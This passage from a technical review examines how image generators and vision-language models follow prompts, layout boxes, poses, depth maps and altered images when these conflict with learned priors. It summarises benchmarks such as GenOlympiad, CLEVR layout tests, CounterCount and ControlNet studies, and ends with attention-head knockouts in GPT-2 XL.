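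Prompts with negation may also be harder simply because they contain more requirements. *NegT2IBench* (2026) controls for this by matching the positive and negated prompts in its set of 4,800 on the number of objects and statements. It also negates attributes and relations while still requiring the objects, so a model can't succeed by leaving everything out.

### Results from late 2026

The newest models still fail many unusual requests, but fewer than their predecessors did. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 prompts that they expected to be difficult for leading image models. One of the nine categories contains prompts that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating a loss. A picture passes only if it meets every hard requirement. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed.

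| Model | Prompts that contradict common sense | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 24.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 38.4 | 40.5 |

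Each GPT-Image release did better than the one before, which fits the CF-World pattern of stronger models handling unusual scenes better. The low scores alone are weak evidence about priors, because the researchers chose difficult prompts and included no ordinary counterparts. The closed models did better on the prompts that contradict common sense than on the whole set, which also includes tasks such as exact counts and circuit diagrams.

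Rewriting the prompt with a language model raised GPT-Image-2.5 from 23.0% to 33.0% in this category. The image model was the same in both tests, so it could draw some of the scenes it had failed once another model had worked out what they should contain. CF-World's scores point the same way, because every model did better when the prompt stated the unusual result. The choice of rewriter matters, however. PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting prompts, left the score at 21.3%. (Other methods change the prompt partway through denoising, or replace some of the words with boxes and poses.)

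GPT-6 Astra did best when it wrote a web page that draws the picture, because code let it set positions and colours directly. If learned expectations about pictures were the main obstacle, drawing with code should help most with scenes that contradict common sense. But GPT-6 Astra's lead over Nano Banana Pro was smaller on those prompts (10.6 points) than overall (16.6 points). This may be partly because a scene such as a celebrating football team is harder to draw in code than a diagram. Hu and colleagues also found that pictures made with code usually looked worse than those from the best image models.

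## Image generation from boxes, poses and depth maps

An image model that works by denoising can take geometric input, called a spatial condition, as well as text. The condition may be a set of boxes, a stick-figure pose, an outline drawing, a depth map (an image in which brightness stands for distance) or a segmentation map (an image that colours each region by what it contains). A box specifies position more exactly than the phrase "on the left", so violations are easier to identify. The model can still violate the condition because it also relies on expectations learned in training.

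### How the condition enters the model

ControlNet adds a spatial condition to Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. Stable Diffusion is a chain of blocks, each of which turns one grid of numbers, x, into another. If F is a block and Θ its weights, the original output is F(x; Θ). ControlNet changes it to

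y = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θ1); Θc); Θ2)

Here c is the condition, which a small network has reduced from a 512 × 512 image to a 64 × 64 grid. Training freezes the original weights Θ and updates Θc, which starts as a copy of Θ. Each Z is a simple layer with its own weights (Θ1 or Θ2), which start at zero. The inner Z scales c and adds it to x, the copied block processes the sum, and the outer Z scales the result and adds it to the frozen block's output.

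At the start of training, both Z layers output zero, so y equals F(x; Θ) and the model draws exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues found that the model then learns to use the condition abruptly, usually within 10,000 training steps. They also blank out half of the text prompts during training so that the copy learns to recognise objects from their shapes alone. *Text2Thermal* (Qazi, Lall and Mukherjee, 2026) applies the same equation to control the layout of synthetic thermal images.

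ControlNet adds the condition's contribution to the frozen block's output, and later layers receive only the sum. It is also trained to estimate noise accurately, not to make the finished picture match the supplied map. The condition therefore influences the picture's geometry but does not guarantee it.

Other models turn boxes into tokens. *Diagnostic Benchmark and Iterative Inpainting for Layout-Guided Image Generation* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes one of these, ReCo, among the models it tests. ReCo rounds each of a box's four coordinates to one of 1,000 values and puts them in the prompt, followed by a description such as "cyan metal sphere". The text encoder processes the coordinates like words, so the model has to learn their meaning from examples. It may learn this badly for positions or sizes missing from the examples.

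A third approach needs no extra training. *Control and Realism* (2025) describes a method that turns a box into a mask, with ones inside and zeros outside, and measures how much of the attention linked to an object's word falls inside it:

E = (1 − attention inside the box / total attention)²

If 40% of the attention for "clock" is inside the box, E is 0.36. At 90%, it is 0.01. The sampler nudges the noisy image to lower E. But E measures only attention, so the finished clock may still spill over the edge of the box or fail to appear.

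Some newer products make layout a normal part of the input. *Level-of-Token Diffusion* (Nakayama, Chao et al., 2026) reports that Ideogram 4.0 was trained only on structured captions that give a box for every element, while Reve 2 plans a layout from the prompt before drawing. Much more training on boxes should help, but a learned network still has to interpret them.

### Measuring adherence

Researchers measure adherence to a box by running an object detector on the image and comparing the detected box with the requested one. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a user requests a clock in a box of 100 × 100 pixels, and the detector finds a clock of the right size 25 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low. The boxes share 75 × 80 = 6,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,000 = 14,000.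 The IoU is therefore about 0.43, below the minimum of 0.5 used in many tests.

If the detector misplaces its box by five pixels both horizontally and vertically, towards the requested position, the shared area becomes 80 × 85 = 6,800, the IoU rises to 0.52 and the same clock passes. Such errors change the IoU more for small objects. A shift of three pixels in both directions reduces the IoU to 0.89 for a 100-pixel square and to 0.39 for a 12-pixel square.

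Researchers check poses and depth maps the same way. A network finds the joints of the people in the generated picture, or estimates the picture's depth, and the researchers compare the result with the input. These networks also make mistakes on real photographs, which limits the score a generator can realistically reach. When Zhang and colleagues ran a segmentation network on real images, its output matched the human labels with an IoU of 0.58. ControlNet's pictures scored 0.35, which is much closer to 0.58 than to a perfect score of 1.

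A detector trained on ordinary pictures may also be worse at finding objects in unusual places, which would make an image model's prior look stronger than it is. Cho and colleagues trained their detector on unusual layouts to avoid this problem. By their measure, it found 98.2% of the objects in correctly rendered scenes, so detector error can explain little of the failure they report.

### Ordinary and unusual layouts

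A clean test for an override would use the same prompt to generate an object in its usual box and in a box of the same size moved at random. It would also record where the model places the object without a box. Misplaced objects that land near this default position would suggest that the prior overrode the box. The available tests come close to this design, but they change other things besides the box's position.

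Cho and colleagues trained three models, all starting from Stable Diffusion, on CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-drawn scenes, so they know exactly what is usual for the models. Each scene has three to ten simple objects, spread evenly, in two sizes and with nearly square boxes. The researchers then requested layouts outside this range. LDM and ReCo place all the objects at once, while IterInpaint, the researchers' own method, adds them one at a time. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5, a detection score with a maximum of 100.

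| Requested layout | LDM | ReCo | IterInpaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLEVR scenes | 91.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| 0 to 2 objects | 48.7 | 36.9 | 80.5 |
| 11 to 16 objects | 20.7 | 12.7 | 87.7 |
| All objects in the centre | 28.0 | 17.4 | 83.8 |
| All objects at the edges | 15.1 | 8.7 | 82.1 |
| Tiny objects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Large objects | 68.2 | 70.5 | 92.6 |
| Wide objects | 12.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
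| Tall objects | 38.5 | 37.8 | 60.1 |
| Average of the eight unusual layouts | 29.0 | 25.4 | 64.1 |

The errors are the most useful evidence about the prior. LDM and ReCo tended to put oversized objects in tiny boxes, and all three models tended to put square objects in long ones. These errors lean towards the sizes and shapes in the training scenes, as they would if the prior overrode the boxes. But a model trained on only two sizes may also be unable to draw a third, and the test has no condition that separates the two causes.

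IterInpaint was trained on the same scenes and did much better on number and position, so limited training data can't fully explain the other models' failures there. However, its pictures of ordinary scenes were less realistic. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 12.7, against 3.4 for LDM and 2.8 for ReCo. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

Unusual positions alone probably don't explain why LDM and ReCo's scores in the table fall from about 90 to between 9 and 28. In a follow-up test with finer categories, all three models scored only slightly lower on central and edge layouts than on randomly spread ones. The new test scenes may differ from the training scenes in other ways. For instance, the original CLEVR boxes contain small errors, while the new ones fit precisely.

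*Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan, 2026) compares computer-generated layouts with layouts from real photographs. The generated boxes were random within rules such as keeping objects apart or putting one above another. The score is the harmonic mean, 2tl / (t + l), of how well a picture matches the text (t) and the boxes (l), so a model needs to do well on both.

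| Model | Random boxes | Boxes from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MIGC | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BoxDiff | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GLIGEN | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Attention Refocusing | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Cross-Attention Guidance | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion, given no boxes | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Stable Diffusion gained the most from realistic boxes even though it never received them, plausibly because it puts objects where photographs usually have them and so matches more of those boxes by coincidence. If so, a high score on realistic layouts partly measures agreement between the prior and the request. But the boxes from photographs also came with prompts written by people, whereas the random boxes mostly came with lists of randomly chosen objects, so the comparison can't establish how much of the gain comes from box position.

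Other studies find poor control without linking it to a prior. In *7Bench* (2025), scores for matching the layout ranged from about 0.05 to 0.5, and models had particular trouble with small boxes. *OverLayBench* (2025) lists five common errors, including generating the wrong number of objects and merging objects whose boxes overlap. Objects could merge because of a learned prior or because the model fails to keep their descriptions apart.

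Product limits can also look like a learned prior. In *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (Cao, Zhou et al., 2025), GPT-4o returned a square image when asked for a 4:3 one. It could produce only three image sizes, none of them 4:3. The model, which is now old, also failed to follow layouts, segmentation maps and poses closely, though the study judged selected examples and reported no failure rates.

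### Very small objects

A learned preference for larger objects might explain why models struggle with tiny boxes, as in the CLEVR test, but there is direct evidence for other causes in aerial images. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) tested FLUX.1-dev, an open image model with an added layout input, on 500 layouts from real aerial images. The typical object, such as a car or ship, was about 12 pixels across.

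To allow for detector error, they ran the same three detectors on the real images and scored only the generated images' shortfall relative to them. If the detectors found 90% of real objects and 58% of generated ones, the shortfall would be (90 − 58) / 90, or about 36%, which is close to the model's actual result. The table combines the shortfalls in presence, position, type and size into one score, where 100 means the generated objects are as easy to detect as real ones.

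| Method | Detectability | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7.6 | 0.44 |
| Boxes, normal guidance | 72.2 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, stronger guidance | 70.7 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, double resolution | 75.4 | 4.92 |
| Boxes, more attention to the layout | 80.1 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, retrained with more weight on objects | 81.1 | 1.00 |
| Boxes, both changes | 85.3 | 1.00 |

The researchers trace the failures to three places where the layout signal becomes weak. Boxes cover only about 1.5% of the area in the training images, so errors inside them contribute little to the training objective. The image tokens give the layout tokens only a small share of their attention. Each layout token covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is larger than most boxes, so it mixes an object with its background.

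The retraining method weights errors inside boxes three times as heavily as errors outside them. If boxes cover 1.5% of the image, their share of the objective rises from 1.5% to (3 × 1.5) / (3 × 1.5 + 98.5), or about 4.4%. The attention method multiplies the weight of each layout token by a constant, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. If the layout has 10% of the attention, a constant of 1.5 raises its share to about 14%. This requires no retraining, so the model must already have had access to the layout information but used it too little.

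A higher w in the earlier formula would produce similar gains, but that doesn't show that a preference for larger objects caused the errors, because a token too coarse for its object would cause trouble even in a model with no such preference. The baseline's pictures also had 10.1 detections per image outside the requested boxes, compared with 4.7 in real images. Some may be requested objects that ended up too far from their boxes, and others may be extra objects that the model treats as normal in aerial scenes.

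### When text, shape and prior disagree

A spatial condition can also be so strong that it contributes to the failure instead of being overridden. *SemanticControl* (Joung, Chae and Kim, 2025) collected 201 pairs in which the shape came from a picture of a person but the prompt named something else, such as a dog shooting a gun. The user wants a dog in the person's pose. ControlNet tends to follow the human shape at the expense of the text, and may draw a figure with a toy dog's head and a human body.

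The prior favours humans, because people shoot guns and play guitars far more often than animals do. Suppose it favours a human guitarist over a cat by 50 to 1, the prompt favours the cat by 200 to 1, and the depth map favours the human by 30 to 1. The odds on a human are 50 × 30 / 200, or 7.5 to 1, so a human appears 88% of the time. With a neutral prior, the odds would be 30 / 200 and a cat would appear 87% of the time, so in this invented case the depth map outweighs the prompt only because the prior also favours a human.

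The experiments don't separate these two influences. A fairer comparison would add scenes where people and animals are equally common, such as a figure lying on a sofa, and take the shape from a person in some cases and an animal in others.

Reducing ControlNet's strength, for example from 1.0 to 0.4, is a simple remedy, but it weakens the shape's influence everywhere. SemanticControl varies the strength by region. It first runs the model with a substitute prompt that fits the shape, such as "a man is holding the guitar", and records where the attention for each word falls. When it then runs the original prompt, it keeps the shape's influence where the words shared by both prompts, "holding" and "guitar", had attention, and reduces it elsewhere. It also adds the attention that "man" received to the words for the original prompt's subject.

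The table gives scores from ImageReward, a model that predicts how people would rate a picture for a given prompt. SmartControl is an earlier method that learns where to reduce the shape's influence.

| Method | Depth maps | Edge maps |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet, full strength | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| ControlNet, strength 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| SmartControl | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| SemanticControl without the added attention | 0.94 | 0.89 |
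| SemanticControl | 1.15 | 1.03 |

None of the paper's automatic scores, including ImageReward, compares the picture with the supplied shape. A method could score higher on all of them by ignoring the pose. The human evaluation is a better guide because raters also considered similarity to the condition. For edge maps, they preferred SemanticControl at least 1.5 times as often as each alternative.

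Not every mismatch causes a failure. Zhang and colleagues reported that ControlNet still produced suitable pictures when prompts conflicted with a sketch. Joung and colleagues found that it coped with mild conflicts, so failure depends on how far the requested subject is from the supplied shape.

Guidance may shift the balance the other way. In *CPO*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) raised the guidance scale of one of their models from 3 to 7.5. The match to the text improved slightly, from 31.68 to 31.97, while the match to the segmentation map fell from 46.40 to 44.81. The text may have gained influence at the map's expense. However, FID also worsened, from 27.2 to 30.3, so stronger guidance may instead have distorted the pictures.

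### Training for closer adherence

Ordinary ControlNet training never points out the difference between the pose a user requested and the pose the model drew. Condition Preference Optimization (CPO), the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, does. The model generates a picture from a real photograph's pose, and a detector extracts the pose it actually drew. Training then adds noise to the original photograph and compares the model's noise estimates under the two poses:

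d = ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, c_true)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, c_drawn)‖²

Here ε is the noise that was added, ε̂ the model's estimate of it, x_t the noisy photograph, and c_true and c_drawn the two poses. A negative d means the correct pose leads to a better estimate. Training pushes d below a small negative margin, and a second term keeps the model close to ordinary denoising. The method applies at every noise level, including the early steps that largely determine the layout. If a model's wrong poses tend to be common ones, CPO trains directly against the override, but we can't tell from the reported scores whether they do.

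The table compares CPO with the model it started from, which was ControlNet for poses and ControlNet++ for the other conditions. ControlNet++ already had some training to match the condition. Higher is better for all the adherence scores except depth error. The ceiling is the score for real images.

| Condition | Adherence before | After | Ceiling | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
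| Pose, photographs | 72.5 | 88.0 | 92.5 | 42.0 | 39.2 |
| Pose, mostly cartoon-style art | 34.5 | 45.7 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 39.9 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | 43.6 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| Edges | 38.0 | 39.3 | 100 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Depth error | 28.3 | 27.5 | 0 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

On photographs, CPO closed 77% of the gap between ControlNet's pose score and the ceiling. But GLIGEN, an older model trained on the same photographs, had already scored 87.8, so much of the improvement may come from a weak starting point. The same detector also supplied the wrong poses for training and scored the results, so the model may have adapted to its habits. In a study of depth and soft-edge pictures, without poses, people chose CPO's picture as the most faithful in 47% to 48% of comparisons and ControlNet++'s in 38% to 40%. (A third model received the remaining votes.)

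Image quality clearly drops in the cartoon results, with FID rising from 32.2 to 39.9. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to training only on photographs. The cartoons test a change of style, not rare poses, and the scores aren't broken down by how common each pose is. The results therefore don't show whether a model asked for a handstand tends to draw someone standing upright.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PixelControl*, focus on fine detail. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which can lose thin outlines and small regions. PixelControl denoises the pixels directly and strengthens the condition where it changes sharply, such as at an object's boundary:

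new contribution = old contribution × (1 + 2S)

S measures how sharply the map changes at each point. The contribution triples where S is 1 and stays the same where S is 0. The method uses this rule for depth and segmentation maps. During training, it also compares the structure of the generated picture with that of the original at four resolutions, to catch errors in the overall layout and the details.

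PixelControl did better than six other methods on all three kinds of condition, but those methods use different base models and training data. Its own baseline, which adds the condition in the ordinary way, gives a fairer comparison. Lower is better in every column except boundary match.

| Version | Depth error | Boundary match | Edge distance | Depth error, small and medium objects | Average FID |
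|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.223 | 0.482 | 12.9 | 0.331 | 35.8 |
| Stronger condition at boundaries | 0.181 | 0.613 | 12.6 | 0.218 | 33.5 |
| Training at several resolutions | 0.167 | 0.641 | 5.7 | 0.202 | 32.7 |
| Both | 0.143 | 0.697 | 5.5 | 0.142 | 30.2 |

Here FID improved along with adherence, so there is no sign that closer adherence reduced image quality. A stronger boundary setting, 4S instead of 2S, made depth, boundaries and FID slightly worse. As with CPO, the test maps came from real photographs, so they described scenes that actually occur, and the prior may often have helped the model draw them. A harder test would move or resize objects in the maps until the scene looked wrong.

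A model can follow each of two conditions less closely when given both, even if the conditions agree. When PixelControl received a depth map and an edge map of the same photograph, its depth error was 27% higher than with the depth map alone, and its edge distance was 18% higher than with the edge map alone.

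## Counting and 3D shape from a supplied image

A model can also take an image as input. A vision-language model cuts the image into patches, an encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and the language model processes these along with the words of the question. The constraint here is what the picture shows. If a dog in the picture has five legs, the correct answer to "How many legs?" is five, even though training has taught the model that dogs have four.

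To test for overrides, researchers show a model an ordinary picture of a familiar subject and an edited copy in which the number of some part has changed, such as a dog with five legs. For the edited dog, "five" matches the image, "four" is the default, and any other number is an ordinary miscount. A correct answer for the ordinary picture shows that the model has learned the usual number, but not that it can count legs, because it could recall that number without using the picture.

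### An extra leg or stripe

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made seven sets of altered images, including a three-legged chicken and an Adidas shoe with four stripes. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered sets, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong answers the researchers had expected.

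The table gives percentages. The last column averages three models trained to mark objects by their coordinates: Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B and Molmo-72B.

| Task | Five models, correct | Five models, expected wrong answer | GPT-5, correct | Pointing models, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2 | 94 | 5 | 56 |
| Logos | 6 | 93 | 15 | 15 |
| Flags | 9 | 89 | 26 | 50 |
| Chess pieces | 26 | 68 | 85 | 32 |
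| Rows and columns of game boards | 2 | 93 | 18 | 39 |
| Optical illusions | 51 | 49 | 48 | 53 |
| Odd cell in a patterned grid | 22 | 43 | 18 | 6 |

The overall averages include two tasks that differ from the other five. The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers and half of the images are unaltered, so 51% accuracy is no better than guessing. In the grids, the expected wrong answer comes from the neighbouring cells, not from what the models learned in training. On the other five tasks, the models were right about 9% of the time and gave the usual count about 87% of the time, so the overall averages understate the effect on familiar subjects.

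People can see the extra legs, though not instantly. Among 78 participants, those who saw each altered animal for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time. Those who saw it for 0.2 seconds were correct 50% of the time and gave the animal's usual number of legs 34% of the time.

### Sixteen newer models

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test with 554 image pairs covering 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads and a Japanese flag with two red circles. The researchers used mostly small numbers to keep the counting easy, and checked every pair by hand. Fourteen open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four answers with reasoning turned off.

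Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on edited ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have made that figure about 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on edited ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%.

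Human accuracy was 98.9% on ordinary images and 97.5% on edited ones. These figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. Everyone had also passed a screening test in which six of the ten pictures were edited, so they had reason to expect oddities. The comparison still shows that the images are clear, but it slightly overstates how well people do.

The models did much worse with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. This may be because an extra tail is visible, whereas a missing leg leaves only a gap.

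Some of the errors probably come from weak counting. On edited images, accuracy fell from 69% when the part in question appeared twice to 20% when it appeared seven or more times. Accuracy did not fall this way on ordinary images, where recalling the usual number is enough. A fairer control would use unfamiliar objects with the same number of parts, so that the model had to count but had no usual number to recall.

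Model size has no consistent effect across the two tests. Accuracy on edited images rose with size in most of the open model families that Alzahrani's team tested, but fell in Gemma 3. In Vo's test, larger models gave the expected wrong answer more often than smaller ones in both Pixtral (72% against 59%) and Qwen2.5-VL (68% against 53%).

### Attempts to shift the answer

Both teams tried to make models rely more on the image. The table gives the change in percentage points on altered images. Vo and colleagues tested five models for the first three rows, and Alzahrani and colleagues tested between four and sixteen for the rest.

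| Change | Accuracy | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Background removed | +21.1 | −40.6 |
| Instruction to use only what is visible | +1.9 | – |
| Request to double-check | +2.7 | – |
| Everything except the counted parts blurred | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some images are altered | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning turned on | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Attention redirected to the counted parts | +3.3 | −4.0 |

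Removing the background had by far the largest effect. For flags, boards and other drawn images, this sometimes meant making the surroundings look substantially different, which also makes the subject harder to recognise. Only about half of the expected wrong answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones. Other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so the models often still failed to count when the default was weakened.

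Blurring tests the same idea with less disruption because the counted parts stay sharp and in place. Its smaller gain suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors, though a blurred image in which the feathers and claws stay sharp still looks like a bird.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether naming the subject matters. Vo's team put names such as "Sudoku" in the questions for two models, and accuracy fell by 4.8 points on average, mostly because of a 17.5-point drop on chess pieces. Alzahrani's team replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change. They infer that the prior comes from the visual side of the model. However, a model may recognise a parrot by sight and then get its usual number of legs from its text training, so the result doesn't establish where the number is stored.

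Examples helped some models. GPT-4.1's accuracy on animal legs rose from 10% to 25% when the prompt included one normal animal and one with five legs, and to 61% with an added hint that the animal being tested had an unusual number. But five is the right answer for 68 of the 91 animals, so a model could use the example and the hint to guess five without counting. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8%, and its responses sometimes contradicted the labels on the examples.

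The effect of longer reasoning is also uncertain. In Vo's test, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to about 40% and then declined, while the usual answer kept getting less common. The models chose how long to reason, so accuracy may have declined because they reasoned longest about the hardest images. Gema's experiments with text puzzles avoided this problem by setting the length. Alzahrani's team turned reasoning on and off in four models, which is a better comparison than Vo's, but turning it on also changed how the models sampled their answers, and each model ran only once.

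Giving models a closer view of the altered part of an image has had mixed results. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested crops and enlarged views. Without either, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones. The better type of view raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but the largest gain among six open models was 0.5. On counting questions, enlarged views lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points. The prompts deliberately mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so this was a harder test than most users would set.

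### Seen but underused?

An image encoder may lose a detail such as a fifth leg, so Vo and colleagues tested the encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. A classifier that used the last layer of the language model scored 89.08%. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

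This suggests that the information reached the language model but had little effect on the answer. However, an image editor had added the fifth leg in each five-legged picture, so a classifier trained on about 5,600 pictures might have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of counting legs. The researchers also used plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which avoid this problem and have no usual number. The classifier scored 99.42% on these drawings, but the complete model scored only 65.52%. LLaVA-OneVision-S is therefore bad at telling four from five even when no prior favors either number, so the prior alone can't explain its failure with animals.

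*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) looks for unused evidence by sampling several answers to each question. With eight samples instead of one, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 points in three models. The paper concludes that the models had access to the right evidence but language priors suppressed it. But repeated guessing would also produce a gain. A model that picked at random from four options would have a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. The rise is good evidence for the paper's conclusion only if it exceeds the gain from guessing on the same questions.

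Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly, and Gemma-3-4B gave them 19.6% more. Lower attention could cause the errors, or the difference could just reflect that some images are easier. Alzahrani and colleagues therefore increased the attention directly, much as Jeong's team did for layout tokens. They doubled or tripled the weight on the counted parts in selected attention heads (the units that each compute their own attention weights), and in some versions they also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

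Accuracy improved in all 14 open models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points, which is direct evidence that the models had underused some of the available information. The average gain of 3.3 points is an upper estimate, because the researchers tried twelve settings and reported the best one for each model. The method also depends on boxes drawn by people to show the model where to look, and an ordinary user's image doesn't include them.

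More attention to the image doesn't always lead to a correct count. In one of Vo's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered four.

The pointing models provide the most practical evidence that a model can use the image it is given. Moondream-2B's counting mode returns a list of coordinates, and the number of entries is the answer. It scored 74% on animal legs, while the five larger general-purpose models averaged 2%. Molmo-72B scored 90% when it marked the legs before answering. Telling the five general-purpose models to locate each leg before counting raised their average by only 0.7 points. The pointing models seem to do better because they were trained to mark objects, and each mark ties the count to a place in the image.

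Models can also learn to choose between the picture and memory. In *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026), the prompt specifies whether the model should use the picture or memory to answer the same question about the same image, and fine-tuning improved performance in every model tested. Together, these results suggest that models often underuse visual evidence. They don't show that this accounts for the whole 42-point drop in CounterCount, since redirecting attention recovered only a small part of the drop and some models count badly anyway.

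### 3D shapes from rotated images

An image-to-3D model must produce a complete shape that fits one picture. In *Twist and Compute*, Fogarty, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested whether Hunyuan3D 2.0, a model from early 2025, depends on objects being the usual way up. They rotated pictures of aeroplanes, chairs and cars by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Rotating a picture doesn't change the object in it, so the model should produce the same shape, only turned.

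They scored the results with ULIP, a network that converts an image and a set of points from a 3D shape each into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. Higher scores are better. For the last column, a small network detected the rotation and turned the picture upright before Hunyuan3D received it.

| Object | Usual orientation | Rotated, average | Rotated, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
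| Aeroplanes | 0.166 | 0.126 | 0.166 |
| Chairs | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.181 |
| Cars | 0.176 | 0.132 | 0.170 |

Rotation lowered the scores by 16% to 25%. Some of that drop may come from ULIP itself, because the test compares each shape with the rotated picture, and ULIP may also work less well on sideways or upside-down pictures. Scoring a good shape made from the upright picture against the rotated one would show how much of the drop comes from ULIP. But the shapes also have visible faults, including collapsed wings and duplicated chair legs, so the scoring method can't explain the whole drop.

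These faults are not clear overrides, because Hunyuan3D often returned a broken chair instead of a normal upright one. The model seems to have learned to build shapes only from pictures in the usual orientation. The problem may begin in its image encoder, which could produce distorted features from a rotated picture, but the researchers did not test the encoder separately.

Extra denoising steps did not consistently improve the results. They can make sampling more precise, but they use the same learned weights and the same description of the picture. If either handles rotated objects badly, more precise sampling will not correct the problem.

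Turning the picture upright works because Hunyuan3D no longer receives an unusual input. The correcting network has 20.3 million parameters, compared with Hunyuan3D's 2.8 billion, and identified the rotation correctly 96.2% of the time. Hunyuan3D doesn't change, so it would presumably still fail whenever the network chose the wrong angle. The network also recognises only quarter turns, so it can't correct a chair tilted by 45 degrees. The edited animals can't be corrected in this way, because making a five-legged dog look ordinary would mean removing a leg that the model is supposed to count.

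## How language models settle a conflict internally

The tests so far mostly compare a model's input with its output. Researchers can also examine and change the numbers a model computes in between to see how a stated fact and a memorised one affect the same answer.

### One prompt through the layers

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". At each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several attention heads, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the stream:

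new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The model computes the next-token scores from the final token's stream after the last layer. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each component contributes to the scores for London and Warsaw. This table uses invented numbers.

| Component | London | Warsaw | London minus Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies the stated answer | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
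| Head that recalls the stored answer | +0.5 | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |

Warsaw leads by 1, so the odds in its favour are e¹ to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model gives it 73% of the time if only these two answers are possible. A knockout sets a component's output to zero. Without the recalling head, London would lead by 2.5 and appear 92% of the time. This sum assumes that nothing else changes, but later layers take the altered stream as their input, so researchers must rerun the model to measure the real effect. The table shows which answer each component pushes towards, but researchers need a knockout to test whether changing a component changes the answer.

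Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used knockouts to trace prompts like this one through GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Feed-forward blocks mattered mainly in the early layers, where they seem to add stored information about the words. The researchers then blocked attention from the final token to selected words. Blocking attention to the question's relation ("capital") had an effect a few layers earlier than blocking attention to its country.

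In the middle and late layers, the final token used information from the false statement. When the model was about to give the memorised answer, blocking the false capital made that answer more likely, but blocking the country's name in the same statement made it less likely. The false statement therefore supplied the competing answer and helped the model recall the true one.

When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it, so an answer that matches a model's memory doesn't always come from memory.

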